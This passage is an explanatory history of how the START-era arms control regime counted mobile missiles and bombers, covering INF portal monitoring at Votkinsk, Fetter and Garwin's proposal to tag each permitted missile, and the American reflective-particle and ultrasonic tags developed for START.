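# Unique identifiers for treaty-limited missiles and bombers, from START to New START

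## Why mobile missiles were hard to count

Unique identifiers are serial numbers that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, put on their long-range nuclear weapons so that each country could track the other's individual weapons. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) required them for missiles that travel by road or rail. In 2010, New START extended them to every long-range missile and heavy bomber under its limits. The agreements of the 1970s did not need identifiers because satellites could photograph the places where the weapons they covered were kept.

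### Weapons a satellite could count

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry nuclear warheads more than 5,500 kilometers from a launcher on land. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launches from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is an aircraft with the range to deliver nuclear weapons to another continent. A launcher holds and fires the missile, and may be an underground concrete silo, a submarine tube, a truck or a rail car. Negotiators use the term "treaty-limited item" for any weapon or launcher whose number a treaty restricts.

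These missiles consist of stages, rocket motors stacked end to end that burn out and drop away in turn. The first stage is the lowest and largest. Many missiles also stay in a launch canister, a tube used to store, transport and fire them, which hides the missile even from someone standing beside it. Soviet officials at first told American inspectors that one truck-carried missile, the SS-20, became so unstable outside its climate-controlled canister that crews never took it out. An American inspection official recalled in a volume from the National Academies Press that the Soviets later took it out, separated its two stages and let the Americans weigh and measure both.

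Treaties also separate deployed from non-deployed weapons. A missile is deployed when it is in or on an operational launcher, and non-deployed when it is in storage, repair, transport or testing.

The 1972 and 1979 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited missile launchers. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a report by the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains the logic. The ICBMs of the day needed large fixed silos, so the number of silos was a reasonable guide to the number of deployed missiles. Ballistic missile submarines are too big to conceal and depend on a very visible network of yards and bases, and the Soviet Union normally kept a high share of its own in port. Counting submarines and their tubes gave the number of SLBMs. Bombers, which SALT II also limited, need large assembly halls (an American B-1B is about 150 feet long), airstrips,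 test sites and guarded bases.

Each side could therefore count the other's silos with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. OTA reprinted a 1989 interview in which a Soviet general, Alexander Maksimov, said space photographs had a resolution of 20 to 30 centimeters, good enough to pick out every player on a soccer pitch. A silo is much easier to spot than a player because it is larger and does not move.

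### Missiles on trucks and trains

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed two mobile ICBMs. The SS-24 carried ten warheads and, in one version, traveled by train. The SS-25, or Topol in Russian, carried one warhead and traveled on a heavy truck. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, translated an undated Soviet note, probably from about 1990, that lists 24 SS-24s on rails and 243 SS-25s on roads. The United States planned mobile ICBMs of its own, the small single-warhead Midgetman on a hardened truck and the ten-warhead Peacekeeper on trains, but never deployed either in mobile form.

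The note shows how much ground a satellite would have had to search. A division of rail missiles, made up of four trains with three missiles each, had up to 10,000 kilometers of track and 350 to 370 stopping places. A division of SS-25s patrolled 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometers, an area about the size of Switzerland or somewhat larger. Normally only about a fifth of the regiments were on patrol or at field positions and the rest were on alert at their bases, but in a crisis all of them would leave.

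If a satellite photographs a missile truck in one forest on Tuesday and a missile truck in another on Thursday, analysts can't tell from the pictures whether there is one truck or two. Observers can watch the bases instead, but OTA described a way to evade this, which analysts called "hot bunking". The cheater builds extra launchers and missiles and rotates them through the legal bases, so that observers never see more than the permitted number there. A count above the limit can suggest that a country has broken it, but is unlikely to be conclusive and may cast doubt on the rest of the data behind the count, according to Steven Fetter and Thomas Garwin in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*.

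Canisters made the problem worse by making stored missiles easier to use. SALT could leave spare missiles unlimited because a silo missile was of little immediate use without a silo. A mobile missile comes in a largely self-sufficient canister and needs much less of a launch site, so stockpiles began to matter. OTA worried that a government could store missiles and launchers in secret, then add them to its existing force on the day it abandoned the treaty. Rail-based missiles could be added fastest, since extra launcher cars could join trains that already had crews and support cars.

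The Soviet Union concealed its mobile missiles to help them survive an attack. A silo's location is fixed, so an accurate enough warhead can destroy the missile inside before it is launched. A missile that keeps moving may survive and can then be fired in reply. According to the Soviet note that Podvig translated, mobile missiles would carry out 90 percent of the Strategic Rocket Forces' tasks in a strike launched after the country had absorbed an attack. The note also raises concerns about American radar satellites and predicts that relying on concealment for survival would become risky around the year 2000. Moscow therefore had good reason to refuse a verification scheme that would show Washington where every SS-25 was.

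American planners had a reason to accept mobile missiles even though they made violations harder to detect. Missiles that can survive a first strike reduce what the other side can gain by cheating. OTA observed that even hundreds of additional illicit warheads might not be enough to threaten a robust mobile force. But negotiators lacked a way to check how many mobile missiles existed without learning where they all were.

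### The INF Treaty and the factory gates

One solution to the counting problem was to ban the missiles entirely. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, of which the SS-20 was the best known. By May 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the history that accompanies the text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, after the United States withdrew.

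Fetter and Garwin give two reasons why a ban is easier to check than a limit. A single sighting of a missile is clear evidence of a violation under a ban, but proves nothing under a treaty that allows 200. A limit also leaves a working force in place, and its training, repairs and testing can provide cover for illegal missiles of the same type or help bring them into service quickly. Their own proposal, the subject of the next section, was to use tags to turn a limit into a ban on untagged weapons. OTA applied the same reasoning to ICBMs and concluded that, purely for monitoring, it would be preferable to ban a whole type of mobile missile, rail or road. Washington and Moscow were instead negotiating, by July 1990, a treaty that would permit 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs.

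Even the INF Treaty's ban was hard to verify at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city in the Urals. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty did not ban. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, as did their canisters and rail cars. The main difference, according to Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, was that the SS-20 had two stages, with a second stage 2.87 meters long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage 3.07 meters long. According to The Moscow Times (2012), American inspectors had to be sure that nobody was smuggling the smaller SS-20 out inside the larger SS-25.

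The solution was portal monitoring, the permanent stationing of foreign monitors at a factory's perimeter and exits. Each country could keep up to 30 people at one plant, around the clock, for as long as 13 years. They could not go inside. The treaty's inspection rules, in the U.S. State Department text, funneled every vehicle big enough to hold an intermediate-range missile or its longest stage through a single portal with at most one road and one rail line. From there the procedure ran as follows:

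- Before a large enough and heavy enough shipment reached the portal, the plant declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least as big as the banned type.
- The monitors could weigh and measure any vehicle on its way out. If it was too small or too light, it went on its way.
- If a large vehicle supposedly held no such missile, they could look inside, and the plant had to show that any big container or covered object was innocent.
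- If it did hold one, they could measure the canister from outside and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could have the end of a canister opened and measure the stages within.

The Americans brought an X-ray system called CargoScan for the imaging. According to Harahan, the eight openings were a deterrent because the monitors picked the missiles at random. One gap remained, since a bare SS-20 is smaller than its canister. The Soviets assured the Americans that nothing between those two sizes would leave the plant, and the Americans agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the canister.

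Soviet monitors were stationed at the corresponding site in Magna, Utah, outside a Hercules Corporation plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II until 1987. The plant still made other motors, and 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles passed through its fence in an average week. The Soviet team chose not to install an imaging system.

Away from the factories, inspectors could also visit former INF bases that now housed other missiles and take neutron readings outside the canisters. These readings indicated whether a canister held one warhead or three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. An SS-25 carried one warhead, while an SS-20 carried three.

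All these measures distinguish one type of missile from another, but they can't tell one SS-25 from the next. The INF Treaty had little need to identify individual missiles, because every SS-20 was going to be destroyed. Its notification and inspection rules therefore deal in quantities rather than serial numbers. A party that moved missiles reported how many it had moved, with the places, dates and means of transport. Just before a missile's destruction, an inspector recorded the "type and number" of the items, where "number" means quantity. The monthly report from the portal likewise gave a count of the vehicles that had left with large missiles. Inspectors may still have noted factory numbers, although the ban did not depend on them. The detailed working procedures were in a separate memorandum of agreement, which the parties amended 16 times in 13 years, according to the U.S. State Department.

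START would allow SS-25s to leave the factory, join regiments, return for repair and eventually be scrapped, with a ceiling on their number throughout. A count at the factory gate would cover only the start of each missile's life.

### Tags, seals and unique identifiers

Three devices can help to follow an object after that point: unique identifiers, tags and seals. A city that licenses exactly 500 taxis could use all three. A unique identifier is applied by the owner, as when the cab company paints each taxi's own fleet number on its door. The number is useful for keeping records, but the company could paint the same one on two cars. The city therefore bolts on a tag, a license plate that is hard to copy and made to break if anyone moves it to another car. A tag may also be a feature the object already has, such as the random grain of the paint on one door, provided that the city has a close-up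 record of it and nobody can reproduce it. A seal, such as the wire and lead on the fare meter, shows whether someone has opened the meter.

In the treaties as signed, a "unique identifier" is the number an owner assigns to its missile or bomber. Under START, inspectors read a missile's number from the launch canister or the first stage, depending on the missile, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*. Documents from 1990 can be confusing because American negotiators also used the phrase for tags that year.

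An inspector looking at a missile may want to know whether it is permitted, whether it is the one listed in the records, and whether other, undeclared missiles exist. For silos, one set of photographs largely answered all three questions, because an undeclared silo would also be visible. For mobile missiles, each question needs its own evidence. A genuine tag shows that the missile in view is one of the permitted ones. A number assigned by the owner lets the inspector compare the missile with its entry in the records, but a match is weaker evidence if two missiles could easily be given the same number.

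Neither of them reveals a missile that no inspector sees. If the cab company keeps twenty unlicensed cars in a locked garage, checking the plates on the other 500 won't reveal them. Someone has to catch one of the twenty on the road or have watched the cars leave the factory. For mobile missiles, OTA thought monitoring production or final assembly probably offered the best chance of deterring or detecting a hidden stockpile.

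## The case for tagging missiles, 1980–1989

In February 1980, before the Soviet Union had deployed either of its mobile ICBMs, Thomas Garwin wrote *Tagging Systems for Arms Control Verification* for Analytical Assessments Corporation, a California firm. The Office of Technology Assessment sponsored the report. In March 1987 Steve Fetter applied the idea of tagging to mobile missiles in a paper for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Fetter and Garwin's joint chapter followed in 1989, in a book on technology and international conflict that Barry Blechman edited.

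By then tagging had become more practical. Inspectors usually have to get close to a weapon to read its tag, and Fetter and Garwin took the INF Treaty as a sign that Moscow would now accept at least some intrusive inspections.

### A ban on untagged missiles

Suppose a treaty allows each side 200 mobile missiles. The inspecting party makes 200 tags, and the owner attaches one to each missile. If nobody can copy a tag or secretly move it to another missile, a 201st missile would have no tag. An inspector who finds an untagged missile has therefore found a violation, and doesn't need to know how many missiles the owner has or where the others are. The limit of 200 then works like a ban on untagged missiles. The sighting could also come from a satellite, or from a citizen of the inspected country who wants the treaty to hold.

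The physicist Richard Garwin (2001), in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, attached a draft article from August 1988 in which he made the same argument with New York's yellow cabs, which carry a metal medallion on the hood to show that they are licensed. (He is not the Garwin who wrote with Fetter.)

An untagged missile shows that its owner broke the tagging rule, but the owner might still be under the missile limit, with only 190 missiles and some unused tags. A cheat could also keep spare tags and attach them to whichever missiles the inspectors were about to visit. Fetter and Garwin replied that holding back tags leaves more untagged missiles for inspectors to find, so the owner has a reason to attach them promptly. They also wanted tags that would work only if attached soon after monitoring began, or that would at least show how long they had been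 in place.

Both sides must also agree on what needs a tag. Fetter and Garwin considered tagging soldiers in Central Europe, who would each carry an identity card with a thumbprint. An inspector might meet an armed man in uniform who has no card, and his government could say he is a police officer or a customs agent. Tags can't settle that dispute unless both sides have clearly defined who counts as a soldier. ICBMs are easier to define because they have no civilian use.

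### Why separate inspections do not give a total

Without tags, inspectors who visit one site at a time learn very little about the size of the whole force. In Fetter and Garwin's example, inspectors visit site A in January and count 30 missiles. In June they count 40 at site B, and in December they count 50 at site C. There are at least 120 missiles if they counted different ones each time, but there may be only 50 if the owner has been moving the same missiles between sites. There may even be far more than 120, because nobody knows what arrived at site A after the inspectors left.

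As Richard Garwin recalled, the Soviet Union once used this kind of confusion by flying the same bombers over Red Square repeatedly so that Western observers would overestimate its air force. A country cheating on a treaty would want observers to make the opposite mistake and count several missiles as one.

Inspecting every site on the same day would solve the problem, but it would take many inspectors and escorts. It would also show the inspecting party where every missile was at that moment, which is the information it would need for a surprise attack. The owner could instead declare how many missiles it keeps at each site. This helps, but it doesn't show that the inspectors have seen everything at the site they visit.

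With tags, a single untagged missile is a violation, so inspectors no longer need to add together the counts from each visit. If all 40 missiles at site B have valid tags, all 40 are permitted, regardless of what is at sites A and C.

### What a tag has to do

Fetter and Garwin listed nine requirements for a tagging system. The argument fails completely without the first three, which concern forgery and fraud:

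- Nobody can copy a tag without detection. Otherwise the owner could make a tag for every extra missile.
- Nobody can fool the tag reader into accepting a tag that isn't there, for example by relaying its signal to a genuine tag on another missile far away.
- Nobody can move a tag to another missile without the inspecting party finding out. The tag may be removable, as long as it shows that someone has removed it.

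A tag could resist copying because it holds secret codes, because it records a natural pattern such as the fibers in a fiberglass canister, or because its maker has built in features unknown to the owner. In the simplest coded version, the inspecting party keeps a master list of secret numbers and each reading uses up one of them, so a forger who intercepts a reading learns only a number that no longer works. Fetter and Garwin suggested testing any design by offering a prize to the first citizen who could defeat it.

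Two more requirements protect the owner. A tag must not help the other side find missiles as they move. A radio beacon on every missile would make counting easy, but an attacking warhead could home in on it. A tag also should not collect intelligence that the treaty doesn't need, such as evidence that many missiles are out of service.

Even a serial number may reveal too much, because repeated readings would let the other side trace the history of each missile. Fetter and Garwin considered tags that would confirm only that a missile was permitted, without identifying it. These are harder to protect, because if every tag holds the same secret, a forger can destroy a few tags to learn it and then copy it as often as he likes.

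The owner will also want to know exactly what it is attaching to its nuclear missiles, but fully disclosing the tag's design would help a forger. Fetter and Garwin proposed that the inspecting party supply twice as many tags as needed. The owner would pick half at random and take them apart to check for homing devices, explosives and cameras. It might not find every subtle feature meant to prevent copying, but it could rule out those dangerous devices.

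A tag must not interfere with the missile, and it must survive heat, cold, vibration, humidity, radiation and some deliberate abuse. False alarms must be very rare, since a tag that fails by accident looks like evidence of cheating. A country planning to cheat might also cause false alarms for a while so that nobody would take the next alarm seriously when it moved illegal missiles. Fetter and Garwin thought it would be acceptable for tagging to cost a few percent of the price of the weapons, which could be tens or hundreds of millions of dollars for a major weapon system.

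### The missile or its canister

A tag needs to be on an essential part of the weapon that is hard to swap. Fetter and Garwin used a tank as an example. If the tag is on a fender, the owner can unbolt the fender and use it to get one tank after another past the inspectors. A tag on the turret is much better, because a limit on turrets is in effect a limit on tanks.

The equivalent part of a missile is usually inside a canister. To read a tag on the missile itself, inspectors would have to open the canister or read through it. Fetter and Garwin also thought that a missile's aerodynamics would probably rule out attaching anything to it permanently. A tag on the canister is easy to reach but identifies only the canister, so the owner could replace the permitted missile inside with an illegal one and still get it past every checkpoint.

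A tagged canister therefore needs a seal as well. Richard Garwin suggested surrounding the canister with a mesh woven from a single optical fiber, so that any cut would show up as a break in the light passing through the fiber. The treaty would also have to require that missiles leave their canisters only at designated repair depots, with monitors at the gates. These measures would complicate maintenance. OTA later considered tagging the first-stage motor as it left the factory, which would put the tag on the missile itself but make it hard to read again.

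### Three ways to read tags

Fetter and Garwin thought the simplest system was probably to have inspectors read the tags on site, because this needed the least new technology. An electronic tag could respond to an infrared signal from a few tens of meters away, much as a television responds to its remote control, and the signal would be too weak for an attacker to home in on from a distance. If the tags took a long time to read, inspectors could check a random sample.

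Reading tags remotely would require fewer foreigners on military bases. A beacon that transmitted constantly would be too dangerous. But if each missile moved every day and its beacon transmitted at random about once every ten days, the beacons would reveal the location of only about a tenth of the force at any time. Alternatively, each tag could record its own movements and report them later. If a satellite photographed a missile at a place and time that no tag had recorded, the missile would be illegal.

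A satellite still has to see the illegal missile, and a cheat would try to hide it. Fetter and Garwin were also unsure whether anyone could build a receiver that was small and reliable enough. In a crisis, an owner who switched off the beacons might appear to be preparing for war, and the other side might feel pressure to attack before its information about the missiles' locations went out of date.

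The third place to read tags is a choke point, somewhere that most missiles have to pass. A junction used by missile trains could have a tag reader, along with scales or X-ray machines to detect a missile-sized object without a tag. Where no natural choke point exists, the parties can build a fence and a gate, as at Votkinsk. Fencing is feasible for a factory but not for the areas where mobile missiles patrol. Fetter and Garwin estimated that ten areas with 100 missiles each would need at least 2,000 kilometers of fence, at perhaps $1 million per kilometer.

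### How often inspectors would find an illegal missile

To show how few inspections tags would require, Fetter and Garwin imagined 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Four times a year, inspectors search a randomly chosen 1 percent of the area, and they have a 20 percent chance of finding each missile in the part they search.

For any one illegal missile, the chance that a particular inspection finds it is 1 percent times 20 percent, or 0.002. The chance that the inspectors miss it is 0.998. Two years of inspections against 100 missiles give them 8 × 100 = 800 chances to find one. If those chances are independent, the probability of missing every time is 0.998 multiplied by itself 800 times, which is about 0.20. The probability of finding at least one illegal missile is the remainder:

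1 − (1 − 0.002)^800 ≈ 0.80, or 80 percent.

The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success in each try. The number of permitted missiles doesn't appear in the formula because inspectors can ignore any tagged missiles they come across. The size of the violation does matter. With 10 illegal missiles instead of 100, the same eight inspections would have only about a 15 percent chance of finding one.

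The strong assumption of independence means that knowing where one illegal missile is doesn't help locate the next, as if the owner had scattered them at random. Real missiles often move together, as the Soviet rail missiles did, traveling three to a train. The table keeps the same inputs but changes where the missiles are. Only the first result is Fetter and Garwin's own. The rows with groups assume that a search area contains either a whole group or none of it.

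| Location of the 100 illegal missiles | Chance of finding at least one in two years |
|---|---|
| Scattered singly across the area | 80% |
| In ten groups of ten | 51% |
| All in one place | 8% |
| Half scattered across the area, half never in it | 55% |
| Never in the area | 0% |

Inspectors who reach a large group of missiles will almost certainly find at least one, but they are much less likely to reach the group. If the missiles never enter the inspected area, the chance of finding one is zero, however many inspections take place.

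Richard Garwin worked out the corresponding number for inspectors who pick individual missiles to check instead of searching an area. If a fraction F of all the missiles is illegal, the number of checks S needed to find at least one with confidence C is:

S = log(1 − C) / log(1 − F)

If a tenth of the missiles are illegal, inspectors need about 22 checks to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. A larger permitted force would require more checks to find the same number of illegal missiles, because they would make up a smaller fraction of the total. This estimate holds only if inspectors are as likely to pick an illegal missile as a permitted one, which is not true if the illegal ones are locked in a mine.

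The same mathematics shows the advantage of a tag over a number that the owner paints on. Fetter and Garwin, in *Tags*, a 1990 chapter about conventional forces in Europe, imagined 20,000 permitted tanks spread evenly over 50 sites. In their example, the owner adds 10 percent more tanks and gives them duplicate numbers, never repeating a number within a site. Inspectors who checked a tenth of the tanks at two sites every week would have a 1.4 percent chance each week of seeing the same number twice, and would need about a year to have a 50 percent chance of catching the cheat. With tags that nobody can copy, they would have a 98 percent chance of catching it after one inspection of one site.

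Painted numbers perform badly in this example partly because the inspectors have no list of which tank belongs where. With a list, they could catch a duplicate as soon as they saw it at the wrong site, without having to find the other tank with the same number. Owner-applied numbers are much more useful when the owner must also declare where each weapon is.

### Why a cheat would refuse the inspection

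All these percentages assume that the owner lets the inspectors in, but Fetter and Garwin doubted that it would if there was an untagged missile to find. Inspectors on foreign soil depend on their hosts, and a government hiding a missile would do better to invent an excuse for delay than to let them find it. The 80 percent is better understood as the chance that the inspections would force a cheating government to choose between getting caught and obstructing the inspectors.

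This leads to what Fetter and Garwin called "a paradox of sorts". Once a treaty has tags, other countries may come to accept only a missing tag as proof of cheating. If the cheat never allows an inspection that would produce this proof, tags could make it harder to act on weaker evidence. Fetter and Garwin expected that in practice the inspecting party would have to respond to refusals, delays, damaged tags or missiles secretly moved off a base before a visit. They argued that tags would still have helped by provoking this behavior, and that the prospect of having to resort to it might discourage a government from cheating at all. That is plausible, but the result then depends on how governments interpret a refusal, and Fetter and Garwin hoped tags would end arguments of that kind.

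Tags also cannot reveal a stockpile that stays hidden. Fetter and Garwin accepted this but replied that tags would stop the owner from mixing hidden missiles with permitted ones. The owner couldn't safely send an untagged missile to a declared repair depot, test range or base. A cheat would need a second, secret system to build, store, maintain, test and deploy its illegal missiles, which would cost much more per missile than the legal one. More people would know about the cheating, and any of them might reveal it. An accident such as a train crash could also expose it. The other side could detect test flights by satellite, and an untested missile is worth much less.

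They thought a hidden force would have to be a sizable fraction of the permitted one to matter militarily, which would make it harder to conceal. But the separate system would not have to be complete. They conceded that troops can train on legal tanks of the same type as the hidden ones, and missile crews can likewise train on legal missiles.

A country that could forge tags would not need a separate system for its illegal missiles. Myers (1989), in *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles*, a master's thesis by an American naval officer, called the fear of forgery unfounded. He argued that a country with secret missiles would want to hide them, not show them to inspectors, and that accurate records would expose any extra ones. This argument works well for missiles that stay hidden permanently, but less well for hot bunking, in which illegal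 missiles take turns in the legal bases and a convincing forgery would be very useful.

Fetter and Garwin's last objection to their own proposal was that tags would make a treaty longer and harder to agree on. Anyone who wanted to avoid a more basic disagreement could fill the talks with technical details, and merely raising the subject might delay a treaty. They concluded that negotiators should add such complications only when an agreement would be impossible without them.

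They wanted the two sides to develop and severely test prototype tags well before any agreement, in a program costing about $10 million. But they also thought it unwise to spend much on hardware until someone had designed the verification system that the tags would serve. By 1989 the START negotiations were already under way, so there was little time to design the system first and then develop and test the tags.

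### OTA's assessment in 1990

Ten years after sponsoring Thomas Garwin's report, OTA cautiously favored tags, especially for use at declared sites. It judged that repeated tag readings at short notice would very likely detect illegal missiles at a legal base, and so would help deter hot bunking.

OTA also saw a use for tags at test ranges. If inspectors read the tag on every missile before a test flight, a secret factory could never flight-test its missiles. Experts disagreed about how much this would matter, since some believed the Soviet Union would never deploy missiles from an untested production line and others believed it would. Firing the motors on a ground stand might also be test enough, in which case inspectors would have to check the tags there too. A cheat who needed only a few test flights might spend a great deal on forging a few tags. OTA's remedy was to let inspectors attach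 supplementary tags later, which a forger would also have to copy.

OTA was more reserved than Fetter and Garwin about estimating the probability of detection. It agreed that one can calculate the chance of detecting a violation when inspectors repeatedly take random samples at declared sites. But it found no objective way to measure how likely a whole verification system was to detect a given amount of cheating, and said that confidence in such a system would remain a matter of judgment.

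OTA listed authentic tags on certain missiles and launchers among the things the United States would probably have to monitor under START. It also reported that some of the American interests involved still had questions about forgery, transfer and practical use, and suggested that the treaty allow better tags to be adopted later.

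## American attempts to build a secure missile tag, 1986–1992

In the mid-1980s the Energy Department, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, hired one of them, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, to develop a tag for missiles' first-stage rocket motors. In about 1988 or 1989, before OTA reported doubts about forgery in 1990, an early version failed a security test sponsored by the Pentagon's Joint Staff. Sandia redesigned the tag, and the department started a much larger program at several laboratories.

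Jim Fuller, who managed the program for the Energy Department from 1990, looked back on it in *US START TID Development Program* (2006). He put the cost to the government at about $30 million over six years, three times what Fetter and Garwin had proposed to spend on prototypes.

### The laboratories and the Pentagon

The Energy Department coordinated the work through a Tagging Laboratory Advisory Group, which ran from 1988 to 1992. Its members came from seven of the department's laboratories, the Defense Nuclear Agency and the National Security Agency. The group chose one laboratory to develop an idea and often a second to attack it. Fuller recalled that money was plentiful, probably because of pressure from senior officials and embarrassment over the failure of the first tag.

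The United States would consider a tag for START only if a Pentagon-led working group on verification technology approved it, so the laboratories could not bring one into the negotiations themselves. The Ungroup, a small circle of trusted officials from different agencies under President George H. W. Bush, had set up the working group. It met monthly and spent nearly all its time on tags. Fuller, who sat on the working group for the Energy Department, wrote that its members were protecting various interests that were often not obvious to the scientists.

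The Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, was responsible for turning laboratory designs into equipment that inspectors could use. No tag was ready for production in 1989, when American officials arranged to demonstrate Sandia's tag to the Soviet delegation. That September the agency hired BDM, a defense contractor, to help develop and test tags. *Tagging RDT&E Volume 1*, which Hill, Dressel and McCann (1994) wrote for BDM, reports the results. The contract began at $3.9 million and grew to a ceiling of almost $11 million and 170,000 hours of work, roughly what 85 people would do in a year. It is unclear whether Fuller's $30 million includes this contract.

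Fetter and Garwin had advised against spending much on hardware before designing the verification system around it, but the program largely developed the hardware first. Fuller recalled that the expanded effort began with few or no formal criteria. BDM collected the requirements for START tags into one document only in October 1990, a month before the first field test of Sandia's tag. In April 1991, BDM recommended relaxing some of the weather and durability requirements because nobody yet knew the conditions in which inspectors would use tags under the treaty.

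The working group approved two designs, in 1991 or 1992 by Fuller's account. One was the improved version of Sandia's tag, and the other used ultrasound to record the missile's own casing.

### The reflective particle tag

Sandia's tag was a patch of clear plastic less than three inches long, filled with small flakes of crushed hematite, a shiny iron mineral. A technician daubed the mixture onto a prepared spot on the motor casing, hardened it with an ultraviolet lamp and added a protective coat. The flakes set at random positions and angles. When a lamp lit the tag from one side, only the flakes at the right angle reflected light into the camera, so moving the lamp produced a different pattern. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, compared the image to a picture of a starry sky.

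The inspecting party took a first set of images when the tag went on and stored them on a removable disk. At a later inspection, the reading went as follows:

1. The inspector lined up a hand-held reader with a mark on the tag. The reader switched on 20 small lamps one after another, and a video camera took one image under each.
2. A computer kept the brightest 1 percent of each image, about 2,500 points out of 250,000, and discarded the rest as background.
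3. The computer shifted and turned each new image until it lined up with the stored image from the same lamp.
4. It gave each pair of images a score for similarity, from 0 to 100.
5. It took the median of the 20 scores. If the median reached a fixed threshold, the tag was genuine.

The score compares the brightness of the two images point by point. If *a* is the brightness of a point in the stored image and *b* is the brightness of the same point in the new one, then

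score = 100 × Σ(*a* × *b*) / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where Σ means adding up over all the points where the images overlap. Two identical images score 100, and two images with no bright points in common score 0. If each image has two equally bright points and they share one of them, the score is 50. A new image that is dimmer throughout gets the same score as a bright one, so small differences between lamps should not matter much.

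The threshold has to balance two errors. A false rejection occurs when the computer fails a genuine tag. A false acceptance occurs when it passes the wrong tag. With readings from September and October 1991, Hill and colleagues calculated the following rates:

| Threshold for the median score | Genuine tags failed | Different tags passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 1 in a million | about 3 in 10²² |
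| 41.2 | 1 in a thousand | about 5 in 10⁴⁹ |

They chose a threshold of 20.6. At 1,000 readings a year, the higher threshold would produce about one false accusation a year, and the lower one would produce one every thousand years.

Nobody can compare 10²² pairs of tags, so the rates in the last column depend on a statistical curve fitted to a much smaller number of readings. They give the chance that two unrelated tags look alike by accident and don't show how well a deliberate copy would score.

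Tolk explained why the tag would be hard to copy, using principles developed by a Sandia colleague, Don Bauder. Anything made to a design can be made again with the same technology, as counterfeiters had recently shown with the holograms on credit cards. A forger can also reproduce any flat pattern or surface feature, however complicated. A random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy. To copy this tag, a forger would have to place thousands of tiny reflective flakes very accurately, each at the correct angle. Inspectors would also examine the tag under a microscope to check that the flakes were the right material, size and shape.

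Moving the tag was supposed to be almost as hard, because the same plastic held the flakes and glued the tag to the missile. The plastic had to grip well enough to break into small pieces if anyone tried to peel it off. When BDM tried to pull tags off sample surfaces, the tags tended to break apart well before they came loose.

Tolk wrote that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag of this kind, and that no other available tag was as secure. Tolk worked for the laboratory that had invented the tag, and the first version had failed a government test. But the improved version had since gone through another security test, at Lawrence Livermore, and the working group accepted it.

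### Reading a tag in the field

BDM tested the earlier version in November 1990. People who were not scientists made tags on samples of missile material and then read them on mock-ups in sunlight, indoors, in the dark and in the cold. They needed no unusual skill or long training. The predicted rate of false acceptance was only 2 in 100 million, but the rate of false rejection was high, especially in extreme cold. Direct sunlight spoiled some images. Scores also tended to drop when inspectors read a tag with a different set of equipment from the one used for the first record.

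At −20°F the equipment's batteries ran flat before its heaters had warmed it up. Engineers improved the power supply but abandoned it as too heavy and short-lived, and decided that the treaty should require the inspected party to provide electricity. Salt and fungus tests had little effect on tags on fiberglass and similar materials. On aluminum and steel, corrosion around the tags lowered their scores by more than 15 points, so metal missiles would need a protective cover.

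Most of these problems had engineering solutions. Sandia's second version was easier to apply, hardened faster, reflected more light and was less vulnerable to tampering. A field test in April 1992 confirmed that it was better than the first.

### The ultrasonic intrinsic tag

Pacific Northwest Laboratories, another Energy Department laboratory, proposed the second design, which attached nothing to the missile. Many solid-fuel missiles have motor casings made of a composite, such as glass or graphite fibers in epoxy resin. The fibers, resin and small irregularities are arranged slightly differently at every spot, and a record of that arrangement would serve as the tag.

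The method was similar to a medical ultrasound scan. An inspector placed a scanner against a marked spot on the casing, with a gel pad between them to carry the sound. The scanner sent pulses into a two-inch square and recorded the echoes at 10,000 points. Each echo consisted of 256 measurements, with later ones coming from deeper in the material. The computer used this timing to pick out slices at chosen depths and compared each with the same slice from the first reading. If the slices were similar enough, the missile counted as the same one. The scan took about 30 seconds and the whole procedure about ten minutes.

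A forger would have to reproduce a random structure inside a solid piece of missile casing. Because the tag was part of the motor, nobody could peel it off. This also addressed Fetter and Garwin's concern about attaching anything to the outside of a missile. Fuller concluded that the most secure tags included features buried in an object, features of the object as a whole, and battery-powered electronic tags.

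BDM tested a laboratory version between June and September 1991 on pieces of casing from a missile manufacturer. Different pieces gave different signatures, and Hill and colleagues thought they were unlikely to be confused, though they published no rate to compare with the reflective tag's. But readings of the same piece were hard to reproduce. They varied with who held the scanner and how precisely they placed it, and were less consistent on fiberglass than on graphite. In some trials, two readings of one spot differed as much as readings of two separate spots. Hill and colleagues called this unacceptable in a treaty tag.

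Nobody knew whether the ultrasonic signature would stay the same over years of heat, cold and damp, and finding out would require long tests on each type of casing. The gel pads did not work below freezing. Ultrasound could not get through the cork and other protective layers that covered most of the composite on American missiles, which left few places to take a reading, especially if the missile was in its canister.

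Fuller recalled that the laboratories had made samples of American and Soviet missile skins and solved the problems with the metal ones. BDM's results cover only composites, so they neither support nor contradict his claim about metal skins.

### How close the tags came to use

According to Fuller, the Pentagon engineered both systems, built multiple copies and began training the agency that would carry out inspections. Hill and colleagues, writing closer to the events, describe the work as less finished.

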